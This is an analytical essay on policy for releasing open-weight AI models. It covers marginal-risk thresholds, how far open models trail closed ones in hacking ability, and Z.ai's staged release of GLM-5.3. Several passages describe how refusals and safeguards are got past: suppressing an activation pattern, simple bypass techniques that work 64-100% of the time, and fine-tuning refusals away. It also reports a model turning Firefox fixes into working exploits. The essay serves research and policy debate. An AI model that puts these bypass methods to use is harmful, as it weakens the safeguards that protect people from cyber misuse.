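The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus, as of January 2025, that openness should be judged by marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds. This can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers. Concordia AI and Z.ai also consider marginal risk, and want the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard evaluation for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well below.

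The two sides disagree mainly about what to compare a downloadable model with. A hosted model is a fair baseline only to the extent that criminals can get it to help them. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, getting that help took anywhere from minutes to many hours. If anyone can get past a hosted model's safeguards in ten minutes, publishing a similar model adds little risk in the short run, although the host can still repair its filters later. If it takes an expert a day, publishing mainly helps the much larger number of people who lack that skill. The argument for a stricter threshold is therefore strongest for subjects that hosts defend heavily, such as biological weapons.

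NVIDIA points out that a model doesn't always carry more residual risk than a complete system. This is a good reason not to put extra restrictions on every downloadable model, and the Framework's narrow scope avoids doing so. The argument is weaker when a company compares two forms of the same powerful model, because both have the same capability.

### Who benefits from having the weights

Defenders can run an open model on their own machines, so a company investigating a break-in doesn't have to send its stolen files to an outside host. They can also adapt the model to their own software, and no provider can change or retire it while they depend on it. The filters on hosted models sometimes interfere with defensive work.

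Some defensive tools exist because their makers could fine-tune a model. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 essay by the American AI company Thinking Machines, cites the winners of the US government's AI Cyber Challenge, who fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI used its open gpt-oss weights to make safety classifiers that check text against a written policy.

Auditors need the weights to run the hostile fine-tuning tests that reveal a model's worst behaviour. Researchers also needed them to discover that suppressing a single pattern in a model's activations can remove its refusals, and that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. The developers of closed models benefit from these findings too.

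The economic benefits are harder to measure. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found little direct evidence of these benefits from advanced open models and relied on comparisons with older kinds of openness, such as an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run.

Many of these benefits don't require the newest model. A researcher studying how refusals work can usually learn as much from last year's weights, and a clinic may be content with a model that has worked reliably for a year. A delay therefore does them fairly little harm. It does more harm to people who defend software, because attackers may already have a better model. Some defenders can get early access through a vetted programme, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may not qualify.

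### How far open models trail

A stricter threshold also matters less if a similar model will soon be public anyway. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, measures the gap in hacking ability between leading open-weight models and the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the gap in general ability with an index that combines many tests.

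| Source | Ability | Period | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, cited by Özcan and colleagues | General, varying by task | 2024 | 5 to 22 |
| AISI | Hacking | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| UK AI Security Institute, using outside data | General | December 2025 | 4 to 8 |
| Epoch AI | General | From January 2026 | 4 on average |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |

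The methods differ, so the two AISI hacking figures are better evidence of a trend than the whole table.

For the July comparison, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

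AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has run fewer tests of that kind. The simulated networks also had no staff trying to stop the attack. However, AISI didn't tune the open models for the tasks, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. Safeguards had little effect on the results. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open model in the comparison, sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again.

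The open models were also cheaper. One run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. Low prices help small companies check their own systems, but they also let attackers make many more attempts.

AISI warned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Moonshot then released Kimi K3, which didn't match it. In a joint British and American test reported by The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models. GLM-5.3 came much closer in August.

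The gap supports both sides. Because it is short, one developer's restraint may delay public access by only a few months, or less if another open developer is almost as advanced. But even a few months can help defenders. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first and says they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

### How small increases add up

Some invented numbers show how quickly the problem that Wallace and colleagues raised, of total risk rising while every release passes a marginal-risk test, could become serious. Suppose developers agree to publish a model only if it raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than a tenth compared with the best open model available. If that chance starts at 1%, then after n releases it is

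1% × 1.1ⁿ

After eight releases the risk is about 2.1%, and after 25 it is nearly 11%. Every release passed because it was compared with a baseline that included the earlier releases. With several companies publishing a few models a year, 25 releases might take only two or three years.

Developers could instead compare each model with what was available on a fixed date. If they agreed never to more than double the original 1%, the first seven releases would pass and the eighth would fail. The eighth developer could reasonably object, though. With the seventh model public, the chance is already 1.95%, so withholding the eighth prevents an increase of only about 0.2 percentage points. That developer alone would have to withhold a model because seven competitors had used up the allowed increase, and doing so could achieve nothing if another competitor ignored the agreement.

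Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. This is sensible, but no company can do much about the trend alone. Resilience can also improve between releases, in which case the danger grows more slowly than the models' abilities.

### Choices between hosting and publishing

Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model further only as evidence of its safety accumulates, rather than choose between "open" and "closed". Thinking Machines has a similar rule of choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step.

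| Form of access | What users gain | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint for vetted defenders | Time to find and fix flaws | Monitor use, add filters and withdraw access |
| Endpoint for everyone | Use of the model in their own products | The same, but with many more strangers to watch |
| Fine-tuning through an endpoint | A model adapted to their own data | Monitor use, keep separate filters and withdraw access |
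| Download for approved users | Full study of the weights, and offline use | Choose who gets the file, but not stop them from copying it |
| Public download | Everything above | Publish new versions and warnings |

Vetted downloads are riskier than they look, because one careless or dishonest recipient is enough to make the weights public.

Thinking Machines believes fine-tuning through an endpoint captures most of the benefits of openness. It sells such a service, Tinker, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The service would suit a company that wants a model to handle insurance claims in its own style, but not a clinic with an unreliable connection or a researcher who needs to examine every weight.

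### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Meanwhile, Z.ai gave selected security partners access and worked on its safeguards. It also opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, thought this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

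The weights came out on 28 August. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives Z.ai's own test results. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws, the score rose from GLM-5.2's 77.2 to 84.5, slightly above the scores Z.ai listed for its leading American competitors. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, still below the competitors' scores.

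Whether GLM-5.3 passes a marginal-risk test therefore depends on the baseline. It added no new ability compared with the best closed models, but in about two months it more than doubled the score for building attacks compared with GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is more relevant to a criminal who can't get past the closed models' safeguards.

*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their usual safeguards. Anyone with the weights could easily have trained away stronger refusals. The team works at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, and accepts that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

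So the delay could reduce the risk mainly by giving defenders a head start, but two weeks is very short for that. The ledger lists an average of about nine flaws per project. Someone has to write a fix for each, the project has to release it, and users have to install it. NVIDIA took 81 days just to publish a fix for the Triton flaws.

Attackers can also use a public fix to find the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working one-click attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received them.

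Concordia AI and Z.ai present GLM-5.3 as an example of structured access, but they don't say which zone the model was in. The restricted stage fits the yellow zone, and publishing the weights fits the green zone. The Framework allows publication only if the risk is acceptable for versions without safeguards, so two more weeks of safety training couldn't move a model from yellow to green. New test results or enough progress by defenders could, but Z.ai would have to show which of these had changed its assessment.

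A longer period of vetted access would probably have kept much of the benefit to defenders while giving them more time. Those outside the programme would have lost out, as would Z.ai if a competitor published first. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for the requirement, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

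Z.ai also had an earlier choice about whether to train GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws. Axios reports that it did, by letting the model practise in controlled environments. Thinking Machines suspects that some dangerous abilities don't appear unless a developer trains for them, though it treats this as an open question. Moonshot left out some hacking material two months later, and its model still improved greatly at hacking. Skipping the practice might therefore have reduced GLM-5.3's ability without removing it.

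### Evaluation rules and staged access

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers' existing evaluations mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four approaches to correct this. Of 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four, and most met none.

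Thinking Machines focuses on who gets access and when, but it also describes the tests behind its decision to publish two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, covering general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and attempts to escape human control. The company also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions were no more dangerous than existing open models, so the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

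It compared dangerous abilities and also examined whether the models' ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make harmful abilities easier to use. But its baseline was the open models already available, so a long series of similar decisions could still add up in the way described above.

The two proposals would work better together. Developers can't widen access in response to evidence if they haven't collected any, and the review by Paskov and colleagues suggests that most haven't collected enough. Test results also don't determine when to stop widening access. Thinking Machines leaves open what evidence should justify the next stage, what should pause a release, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework with stop conditions.

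Both proposals rely on developers' cooperation. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous. Government bodies have recognised restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* finds no clear mechanism for implementing such restrictions.
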